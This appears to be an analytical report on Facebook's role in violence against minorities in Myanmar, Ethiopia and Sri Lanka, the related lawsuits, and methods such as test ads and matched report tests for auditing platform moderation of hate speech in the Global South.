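In 2018 the UN's fact-finding mission called Facebook a "useful instrument" for people spreading hate and its response slow and ineffective. It also called for an examination of how far Facebook posts had led to real violence. According to MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive Lawsuit Against Meta Over Rohingya Genocide*, BSR, which Facebook had hired to assess its effects in Myanmar, concluded the same year that the company hadn't done enough. Facebook agreed. In late August 2018, a year after the attacks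 began, it removed the accounts of army leaders. Critics quoted in DFRLab's *Inauthentic anti-Rohingya Facebook assets in Myanmar removed* (2020) considered this too late.

In *The Social Atrocity* (2022), Amnesty International concluded that Meta had "substantially contributed" to the atrocities against the Rohingya in Myanmar because its algorithms promoted hateful posts. According to PBS News' *Amnesty report finds Facebook amplified hate ahead of Rohingya massacre in Myanmar* (2022), the company had long described Facebook as a neutral platform that malicious people misused and that had failed to moderate them properly. Meta mainly needed more and better reviewers if its account is right, but if Amnesty is right, even a much larger team would have been working against Facebook's own recommendations.

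On November 19, 2026, the International Court of Justice ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, according to CBS News' *Myanmar committed genocide against the Rohingya, U.N. top court rules* (2026). The judgment, International Court of Justice's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), has a separate part on the "Facebook military network" and treats anti-Rohingya hate speech as one of the factors from which the judges could infer that Myanmar intended to destroy the group. deHahn's *International Court of Justice's judgment on Myanmar's genocide of Rohingya people* (2026) reports that the judges found the state's portrayal of the Rohingya as subhuman and violent had contributed to a climate for targeting them.

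The ruling is strong evidence about the army, but it doesn't establish how much Facebook contributed to the violence. The case was between two states, so Meta was not on trial. Hateful posts can also be evidence of an army's intent even if no soldier shot anyone because of them.

### Ethiopia

The clearest case linking particular posts to a killing during the war in Tigray was that of Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor at Bahir Dar University in the neighbouring Amhara region. In October 2021, Facebook posts gave his name, photo and workplace and accused him of supporting Tigrayan rebels. His son Abrham reported them. On November 3, gunmen followed the professor home and shot him. According to Amnesty's *A Death Sentence for My Father* (2023), Facebook told Abrham eight days after the killing that one of the posts broke its rules.

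Haugen's documents show that Facebook had ranked Ethiopia among the places most at risk, and that staff had warned colleagues about armed groups using the platform to incite violence. Yet the company's safety systems covered only two of the country's languages. Time reported in 2022 that about 25 moderators in Nairobi were responsible for Ethiopia, a country of more than 110 million people.

Amnesty concluded that Meta had contributed to human rights abuses. Meta rejected this, saying that Ethiopia was one of its highest priorities and that it had expanded its ability to find harmful posts in Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya. In December 2021 the Oversight Board had advised Meta to commission an independent assessment of its role in the conflict, like those it had commissioned for Myanmar and Sri Lanka.

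### Sri Lanka

In February 2018 a false rumour spread on Facebook that Muslims in the Sri Lankan town of Ampara were secretly sterilising the Sinhalese majority. A mob attacked a Muslim restaurant there after its cashier, who spoke little Sinhala, seemed on video to admit putting something in the food. The following week, after several Muslim men had fatally beaten a Sinhalese truck driver, rioters burned Muslim homes, shops and mosques around Kandy. At least two people died, and the government blocked Facebook for about a week.

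Researchers at Sri Lanka's Centre for Policy Alternatives had described anti-Muslim hate on Facebook as early as 2014, in *Liking Violence*. During the riots, a user reported a post that called for killing all Muslims, including children, and Facebook replied that the post broke no rule (Taub and Fisher, 2018). *Where Countries Are Tinderboxes and Facebook Is a Match*, their article in The New York Times, also reported that Facebook wouldn't say how many Sinhala-speaking reviewers it had. A contractor's 25 vacancies for such reviewers had been open since the previous June.

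Facebook hired the consultancy Article One, which concluded in an assessment published in 2020 that hate speech and rumours on the platform may have led to violence. Facebook apologised for "the very real human rights impacts that resulted". It said it had since hired more reviewers who knew the necessary languages and begun automatically detecting hate speech in Sinhala.

To apologize for "impacts" is to accept some responsibility, but Article One's phrase "may have led to" is a weaker claim than "substantially contributed", which Amnesty used about Myanmar. Article One's wording also seems more accurate here, because nobody had measured how many rioters had seen the posts.

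### The Rohingya and Ethiopian lawsuits

No court has decided whether Meta is liable for violence in any of these countries. Two anonymous Rohingya women sued the company in the United States in a proposed class action that began in 2021. One of them had fled after the army detained her father in 2012, so the case also concerns attacks well before 2017. A district court dismissed the case because the women had missed a two-year deadline for suing.

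On April 28, 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal on different grounds, citing Section 230, an American law that protects internet companies from liability as publishers of what their users post. The women argued that they were suing over Facebook's design, which they said rewarded hateful posts with attention. The judges answered that recommending posts is itself publishing, and that the complaint didn't plausibly show that the algorithm treated anti-Rohingya posts differently from others. The women also complained that people could report posts only in English. The court didn't consider whether that claim could succeed, because the women's lawyers had barely developed it.

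All three judges nevertheless asked the full court to reconsider how broadly it reads Section 230, according to Goldman's *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*. Goldman, a law professor who supports a broad reading, criticises them for raising the subject at all. He adds that a change in the law might not save the case, since the appeals court never said the deadline ruling was wrong. The women have asked for a rehearing, which Meta opposed in June, according to Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*. No decision had been reported by early December 2026.

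Abrham Meareg sued Meta in Kenya in December 2022, together with the Ethiopian researcher Fisseha Tekle and a Kenyan rights group. They filed there because moderators in Nairobi had handled Ethiopian posts. They want a compensation fund of about $1.6 billion, more moderators, and changes to Facebook's algorithm. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over an American company in this matter. In April 2025 Kenya's High Court ruled that it could hear the case, but it did not decide whether Meta helped cause the professor's death. If the case gets to a full hearing, Section 230 won't automatically protect Meta in Kenya, and the judges might have to consider the evidence on causation that the American courts never reached.

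### "Contributed to" and "caused"

Suppose that in one month 20 of 1,000 towns would have an attack on a minority even without hateful posts, and that the posts raise this to 30. The posts then caused ten attacks that would not otherwise have happened. But nobody could tell which ten, and for any one attack the chance that the posts made the difference is only one in three. A researcher could therefore be confident that online hate contributed to the violence, while a court correctly rejected every claim about an individual attack.

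The platform's share is smaller still. If better moderation had prevented half of the exposure, and attacks had fallen in proportion, there would have been 25 attacks instead of 30, and moderation failures would account for the other five.

Most evidence from the Global South concerns the timing of attacks and the attackers' motives. In October 2026, attackers threw petrol bombs at a Rohingya settlement in Johor, Malaysia, after two viral Facebook clips seemed to show Rohingya youths insulting Malays. Police believe the clips triggered the attack, according to New Mandala's *Online hate endangers the Rohingya as ICJ rules* (2026). In Indonesia, hundreds of young people stormed a Rohingya shelter in December 2023 and forced 137 refugees onto trucks. The UN refugee agency blamed a coordinated online campaign. Both explanations are plausible, but the attackers and the people who spread the online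 material may have shared a hostility that was growing anyway.

Offline events can also increase online hate. New Mandala cites a count of 1,318 hate speech events in India in 2025, nearly all of which first appeared on social media as videos or livestreams. Towns may have a lot of online hate simply because speakers hold many rallies there.

The best quantitative studies avoid this problem by using differences in exposure unrelated to local hostility, but they come mostly from richer countries. *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2021) examined more than 3,000 attacks on refugees in Germany. In weeks with many anti-refugee posts on the far-right AfD party's Facebook page, attacks rose more in towns where more people used the page. This link largely disappeared during local internet outages. An outage doesn't change what people think of refugees, so the posts themselves probably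 had an effect.

*Social Media and Xenophobia* (Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues, 2019) compares Russian cities where the social network VK spread early with those where it spread late, a difference that depended partly on where its founder's fellow students came from. Ten per cent more users led to about 20% more ethnic hate crimes in cities where nationalists had been strongest, but had no clear effect where they had been weak. If this holds elsewhere, platforms should expect the most danger where hostility is already high, as it was in Myanmar and Sri Lanka.

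The closest African comparison is a study of radio during the Rwandan genocide. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) compares villages that could receive a station calling for the killing of Tutsi with villages where hills blocked the signal. It attributes about 10% of participation in the genocide to the station's broadcasts. Madden's comparison was therefore reasonable, though the estimate also implies that most of the killing would have happened without the station.

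These studies show what happens when hateful messages reach more people, but there is less evidence on whether moderation reduces violence. In *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (2022), Jiménez-Durán, Müller and Schwarz studied Germany's law on removing online hate speech. They found that posts became less hateful and that attacks on refugees fell more in areas with many far-right Facebook users. The effect was small, at about 1% for each standard deviation of far-right Facebook use.

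Moderation could have a larger effect on violence in a country where Facebook is the main source of news and the police are slow to stop a mob. Of the three cases, Sri Lanka in 2018 probably fits this description best, since civilians carried out the attacks in response to rumours. In Myanmar, soldiers carried out a campaign ordered by their commanders, and they would very likely have attacked the villages even if Facebook had deleted every post. Faster moderation might still have reduced the number of civilians who joined in or approved. In Bahir Dar, the posts told strangers who the professor was and where he worked, and Facebook had about three weeks to remove them between his son's report and the killing. Whether removing them would have saved him depends on whether the gunmen already knew where to find him.

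## Auditing a platform from outside

Because Meta doesn't count hate speech by the group it attacks, outsiders who want such figures have to produce their own. Their main methods answer different questions:

| Method | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Test ads | Whether a platform's first check stops an obvious violation | Whether a later check would have stopped it, or how ordinary posts fare |
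| Report and wait | How often reports of chosen posts lead to removal | How much hate the platform had already removed |
| Matched posts | Whether two languages get the same response | Why the responses differ |
| Harmless test posts | Whether a platform removes or hides particular lawful posts | How often this happens to real users |
| Random sample of all posts | What share of hate stays up | Who removed the rest, and why |
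| Interviews and workshops | What people experience, and why they don't report | How common it is |

### Test advertisements

To test a platform's ad review, an auditor opens an advertiser account, writes an ad that plainly breaks the platform's rules, schedules it for a later date and submits it. The auditor notes whether the platform approves the ad, then deletes it before any user sees it.

The campaign group Global Witness has run more than ten such tests, in countries including Brazil, Ethiopia, Ireland, Kenya and Myanmar. *Facebook's system approved dehumanizing hate speech*, published by PBS, reports that for the 2022 Ethiopian test the group wrote 12 ads calling for the murder of Amhara, Oromo or Tigrayan people. Facebook approved them all, although Global Witness says the company had called its efforts to catch hate speech in Ethiopia "industry-leading". A Meta spokesperson acknowledged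 that the ads "shouldn't have been approved in the first place". Global Witness then submitted two more ads in Amharic, and Meta accepted both.

Facebook also approved 20 hateful ads in Kenya before the 2022 election, half in Swahili and half in English. After Meta published a blog post about its election preparations, Global Witness resubmitted one ad in each language, and Facebook approved both again, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) reported.

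In South Africa, Global Witness and a local legal group submitted real examples of hate speech as ads to Facebook, TikTok and YouTube in English, Afrikaans, Xhosa and Zulu. The platforms approved everything except one ad, which Facebook rejected in English and Afrikaans but approved in Xhosa and Zulu. That exception suggests a language gap, but the bigger problem was that the checks mostly failed in English too. In a later South African test, the same three platforms and X approved violent misogynistic ads, according to Global Witness.

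The most detailed public account of such a test is Ekō's *As India election underway* (2024). Ekō, a corporate accountability group, worked with India Civil Watch International and submitted 22 ads to Facebook in five languages during India's 2024 general election. Meta approved 14 within 24 hours, rejected five for hate speech or incitement, and rejected three because they might be political ads, which need an authorised account. Excluding those three, Meta recognised forbidden content in 5 of 19 ads.

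The three extra approvals in APC's account of this test don't appear in Ekō's report. Ekō does say that it got rejected material, including a call to burn Muslim places of worship, past the filter by changing a few words or the image, but it doesn't say how many ads passed this way. Two of the 14 approved ads weren't hate speech but claimed that people were destroying voting machines and called for an uprising, so the test measured how well Meta stopped forbidden ads in general.

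The companies object that approval is not the final check. Meta told Storyboard18 that it reviews ads "both before and after an ad goes live", and that it couldn't comment on the Indian ads because the researchers had deleted them. Google made a similar argument after YouTube approved 48 ads containing Indian election disinformation. Newslaundry's *YouTube nod to 48 ads with disinformation on Indian elections* (2024) quotes Google's reply that "not one of these ads ever ran on our systems".

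The objection is partly fair, because auditors who delete an ad before it runs can't see whether a later check would have caught it. But they can't responsibly let a call for murder run to find out. There is also evidence that the first check can work. ThePrint reports that all the test ads Global Witness submitted in the United States were rejected. Unless those ads were easier to recognise, the first check worked less well in India. A company could show whether its later checks work by letting auditors send marked ads through every stage of review without showing them to users.

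Ad review may also differ from the moderation of ordinary posts. Platforms check ads before anyone sees them, whereas most posts appear at once and may face user reports and further checks later. Ads have extra rules, and the two systems may use different filters and thresholds. Approval of a hateful ad therefore doesn't prove that the same words would stay up in a comment. It still suggests that moderation of posts is weak, because a platform has fewer ads than posts to check and can take longer over each one.

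These tests date from 2022 to 2024, before Meta gave much of its review work to language models, so they don't show how well its ad review works now. Ekō also didn't report submitting harmless ads about Muslims for comparison. Such ads would have helped show whether Meta's five rejections were based on the meaning of the text or only on certain words.

### Reporting posts and waiting

A report-and-wait test examines ordinary content. Auditors find posts that seem to break the rules, report them as any user could, and check later which are still online.

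For India Hate Lab's *Social Media and Hate Speech in India* (2025), researchers reported 183 videos to the platforms on January 16 and 17, 2025, with 135 on Facebook, 43 on YouTube and 5 on Instagram. The videos showed speeches that called for or incited violence, in several Indian languages, including Hindi, Marathi and Malayalam. By February 6, Facebook had removed three videos and the other platforms none. Meta had relaxed its hate speech rules nine days before the test began, but it still banned incitement to violence, so the new rules don't explain the result.

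India Hate Lab belongs to a US nonprofit that later repeated the exercise with Hindu nationalist pop songs attacking Muslims and Christians. Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *Profiting from Hate Music* (2026) describes how researchers reported 225 songs in October and November 2025 and followed them until the spring. The same group had earlier reported Instagram posts showing attacks by "cow vigilantes", who assault people transporting cattle, many of them Muslims. The table adds two tests by other organisations:

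| Reported material | Platforms | Reports | No longer available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misogynistic videos in Hindi and English, results from 2024 | YouTube | 79 | 0 |
| Cow vigilante violence, 2024 | Instagram | 167 | 0 |
| Speeches inciting violence, early 2025 | Facebook, YouTube, Instagram | 183 | 3 |
| Hate songs, 2025–26 | YouTube, Spotify, Instagram, Apple Music | 225 | 18 |
| Extremist accounts and posts, early 2026 | Instagram | 253 | 19 |

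A post can disappear without the platform removing it. Of the 13 songs that disappeared from YouTube, uploaders had "unlisted" at least three themselves, so anyone with the link can still play them. YouTube displayed a removal notice for two. The cause of most other disappearances is unknown, so the four platforms removed between 2 and 15 of the 225 songs, or 1% to 7%.

The reporting tools also affected the song test. Spotify's form kept failing, and reporting a single song by live chat took 33 minutes. On Instagram, the researchers reported videos that used the songs but couldn't flag the audio as the problem, so a reviewer may have seen only harmless pictures. Apple Music only requires songs to be legal in the country where people listen, so the researchers had to judge them by Indian law. These obstacles matter to users, but they make it hard to compare the platforms' decisions.

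Auditors can report only content that the platform hasn't already deleted, so a low removal rate in such tests doesn't show what share of all hate the platform leaves up. Suppose a platform removes 900 of 1,000 hateful videos within an hour. If an auditor then reports the remaining 100 and it removes two, the test gives a removal rate of 2%, although the platform removed about 90% of the total.

Auditors could reduce this problem by listing speeches from newspaper reports and then looking for the videos. Some of the speeches would never have been filmed, but the platform's earlier removals wouldn't have shaped the list. India Hate Lab, by contrast, first finds many speeches on social media, though it confirms each one with at least two independent sources.

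Neglect of the Global South may not explain the Indian results, because Instagram responded about as weakly to the Anti-Defamation League, a US group that fights antisemitism. It removed 19 of the 253 accounts and posts that the league reported, or 7.5%, and said in 20 cases that it lacked the capacity to act, according to Jewish Insider (2026). By comparison, 4 of 41 Instagram videos, or about 10%, disappeared in the song test. The samples are too different for a fair comparison, but they give no sign that Instagram handles reports much better for Americans.

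The YouTube test came closer to a fair comparison. Global Witness and India's Internet Freedom Foundation tested reporting in both India and the United States. Elliott (2024), in *Hate Speech Proliferates on YouTube in India, Research Finds*, reports that hateful videos stayed up in both Hindi and English. YouTube put an age restriction on one of the 79 videos and left the others alone. With so little enforcement, the test couldn't reveal a gap between the languages.

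Publicity sometimes gets more content removed than reporting it to the platform does. About two weeks after India Hate Lab published its 2025 findings, Meta removed two Facebook pages and three Instagram accounts linked to T. Raja Singh, a BJP politician it had banned in 2020, according to The News Minute's *India Hate Lab impact*. Supporters soon rebuilt the network. India Hate Lab's *Hate Speech Events in India* (2026) lists Instagram accounts associated with him that together had more than 280,000 followers. Auditors should finish counting before they contact the company or the press, or their results will include removals prompted by the publicity.

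### A demonstration in Sri Lanka

*Deepfakes in the Global South* (Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues, 2026) reports a more striking language gap. The researchers held online workshops with 49 journalists, lawyers, fact-checkers, activists and others in Sri Lanka, India and Bangladesh. In the Sri Lankan workshop, a technologist demonstrated that manipulated political content in Sinhala had stayed online for weeks despite several reports, while similar English content was gone within hours.

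This comparison is weaker evidence than a matched test, even if every detail is right. Gamage and colleagues don't say how many posts the technologist compared, and they call the English content only "superficially similar". The posts may have differed in audience, who reported them or how clearly they broke a rule. They were also political fakes, which platforms may handle under different rules from hate speech.

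People also tend to show their most striking examples. Suppose a platform treats both languages identically and quickly removes half of all reported posts. For any pair of English and Sinhala posts, there is a 25% chance that it quickly removes the English one and leaves the Sinhala one up. Someone who watches ten pairs has a 94% chance of seeing this at least once.

Gamage and colleagues write in their discussion that participants in all three workshops described English content disappearing faster, but that comparison appears in their results only for Sri Lanka. They also call Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha's interviews with 22 filter builders an audit of automated moderation, which makes the measured evidence for a language gap seem stronger than it is. The demonstration is still a good reason to run a proper test, and it suggests measuring the time to removal as well as the final count.

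### A matched test

Suppose a team wants to know whether Facebook responds equally to reports of anti-Muslim hate in Sinhala and in English. It could proceed like this:

1. Native speakers collect public posts that break the same part of the hate speech policy, for instance by comparing Muslims to animals. They take only one post per account, because a single ban could otherwise remove many posts at once.
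2. Three native-speaking labellers per language, including at least one Muslim, judge each post independently under Facebook's written policy. Bilingual labellers check some posts from both sets to make sure the two teams apply the same standard.
3. The team matches each Sinhala post with an English one of similar severity, format, age and audience, until it has 200 pairs.
4. It picks 100 pairs at random and reports both posts in each, once, in the same category and from similar accounts. It leaves the other 100 pairs unreported for the moment.
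5. It checks all the posts after one day, one week and four weeks, recording views and any notice from Facebook. Then it reports the remaining pairs.

The unreported posts show how many of the reported ones would have disappeared anyway. If 10 of the 100 reported Sinhala posts and 4 of the 100 unreported ones are gone after four weeks, the reports probably account for about six removals. None of the tests in the table above appears to have had such a comparison group.

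Ten removals in 100 reports also don't mean that the true rate is exactly 10%. If the posts are a random sample of similar ones, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 17%. The gap between two languages is even less certain:

| Sinhala posts gone | English posts gone | Gap | 95% confidence interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 100 | 18 of 100 | 8 points | −2 to 18 points |
| 10 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 20 points | 9 to 31 points |

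In the first row, Facebook may be treating both languages equally. The team would need roughly 300 reported posts in each language to have a good chance of detecting a true gap of eight points. It should set the sample size and waiting time in advance, because otherwise it may be tempted to stop when the result looks most dramatic.

Even a clear gap would leave the cause uncertain, because Facebook might have misidentified the language, translated the posts badly or sent them to an overworked team. A second test could change one thing at a time. For the Chakma woman, the most useful version would compare Bengali slurs in Bengali script with the same slurs in Latin letters.

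### Protecting the people involved

Auditors shouldn't write new hateful posts, because real people could see them before a moderator does. If an existing post names someone and calls for an attack, leaving it unreported for four weeks to preserve the experiment would be indefensible. The auditors should immediately send it to every contact they have and exclude it from the comparison.

Labellers and reporters may belong to the group under attack, so they shouldn't report from personal accounts, and the team should keep their names separate from the list of posts. Publishing links would give hateful posts a new audience and could expose their victims. Separate test accounts are safer, but they may break a platform's rules and can affect the results. Ekō used dummy accounts that were outside India and couldn't get the authorisation Meta requires for political ads.

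Auditors face legal risks too. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in August 2023, claiming that the group's research had cost X tens of millions of dollars in advertising. APC recounts that a court dismissed the case in March 2024. A small organisation in Dhaka might not be able to afford lawyers for seven months. Local law can add to the danger if police treat an audit of hate by the ruling party's supporters as an attack on the government.

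### What interviews find and counts miss

A report-and-wait test misses people who cannot find a way to report. In the Bangladeshi workshop, a lawyer said they could find no platform contact who would accept takedown complaints on behalf of clients. Such a case would not appear in a count of rejected reports. Participants also described victims with severe anxiety and, in extreme cases, suicidal thoughts. Feminist groups supported some victims through encrypted channels, which participants considered safer than formal reporting.

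Interviews can also reveal failures in the moderation process that removal rates don't show, since those rates measure only whether content was taken down. An Indian fact-checker submitted forensic evidence that election content was fake, but the content stayed up and the fact-checker received automated rejections citing insufficient evidence.

But 49 people recruited through professional networks can't show how often these things happen. Several may have had the same well-known cases in mind, and none could have noticed hateful posts that a platform deleted before they saw them. Most were urban professionals, so the evidence about rural women is mainly secondhand. A count can also correct a shared belief, such as the belief that YouTube protects English speakers better, which the result for Hindi and English contradicts.

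User complaints and experiments work best in sequence. For The Markup's *How We Investigated Shadowbanning on Instagram* (2024), journalists first collected complaints about how Instagram treated users' posts on the Israel–Hamas war. Users described missing appeal options, removals under rules their posts didn't seem to break, and unexplained drops in their audience. The journalists then designed experiments to recreate those experiences. This approach suits audits of over-moderation well because auditors can run the tests with harmless posts of their own.

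### Closed data and worldwide totals

Most of these methods are substitutes for a random sample of everything people post. Tonneau and colleagues had such a sample for a single day on Twitter, before platforms restricted researchers' access. Without such data, auditors search by hand and find mostly the accounts and words they already know, so they miss hate against small communities that nobody is tracking.

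Companies' transparency reports don't fill the gap. PBS's *For far-right groups in India, Instagram has become a place to promote* cites a quarterly report in which Meta said it had acted on 15 million Instagram items worldwide for hate speech or incitement. That total can't show whether Instagram removed any in Sinhala. In 2022, Meta reported acting on more than 37,000 pieces of hate speech in Kenya over six months, but that count doesn't show what share of the country's hate speech it acted on, which could have been most of it or one percent.

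Figures for a single country can also be hard to interpret. Surya and Usmani report in *Blocked, never told why* that Meta restricted 5.44 million pieces of content in India in the first half of 2026, 194 times as many as a year earlier. The total doesn't show how many were hate speech and how many were lawful criticism or satire. A rise in restrictions could therefore mean better protection for minorities, more censorship of them, or neither.

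The European Union's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from the largest platforms through a national regulator. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and keep the data secure. The act also requires platforms to give qualifying researchers, including those at nonprofits, access to public data. Most countries in the Global South offer no comparable right.

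The European right covers research on risks within the EU. A team might be able to study Bengali hate speech that affects Bangladeshis in Italy, but it would find it harder to justify a request for data on Chakma users in Bangladesh. The act's transparency rules require the largest platforms to report their moderation staff and accuracy for official EU languages, but not for Bengali, Amharic or Sinhala. Spanish and Portuguese speakers in Latin America get some useful figures from these reports, though the figures don't show how many of the reviewers know Peru or Brazil.
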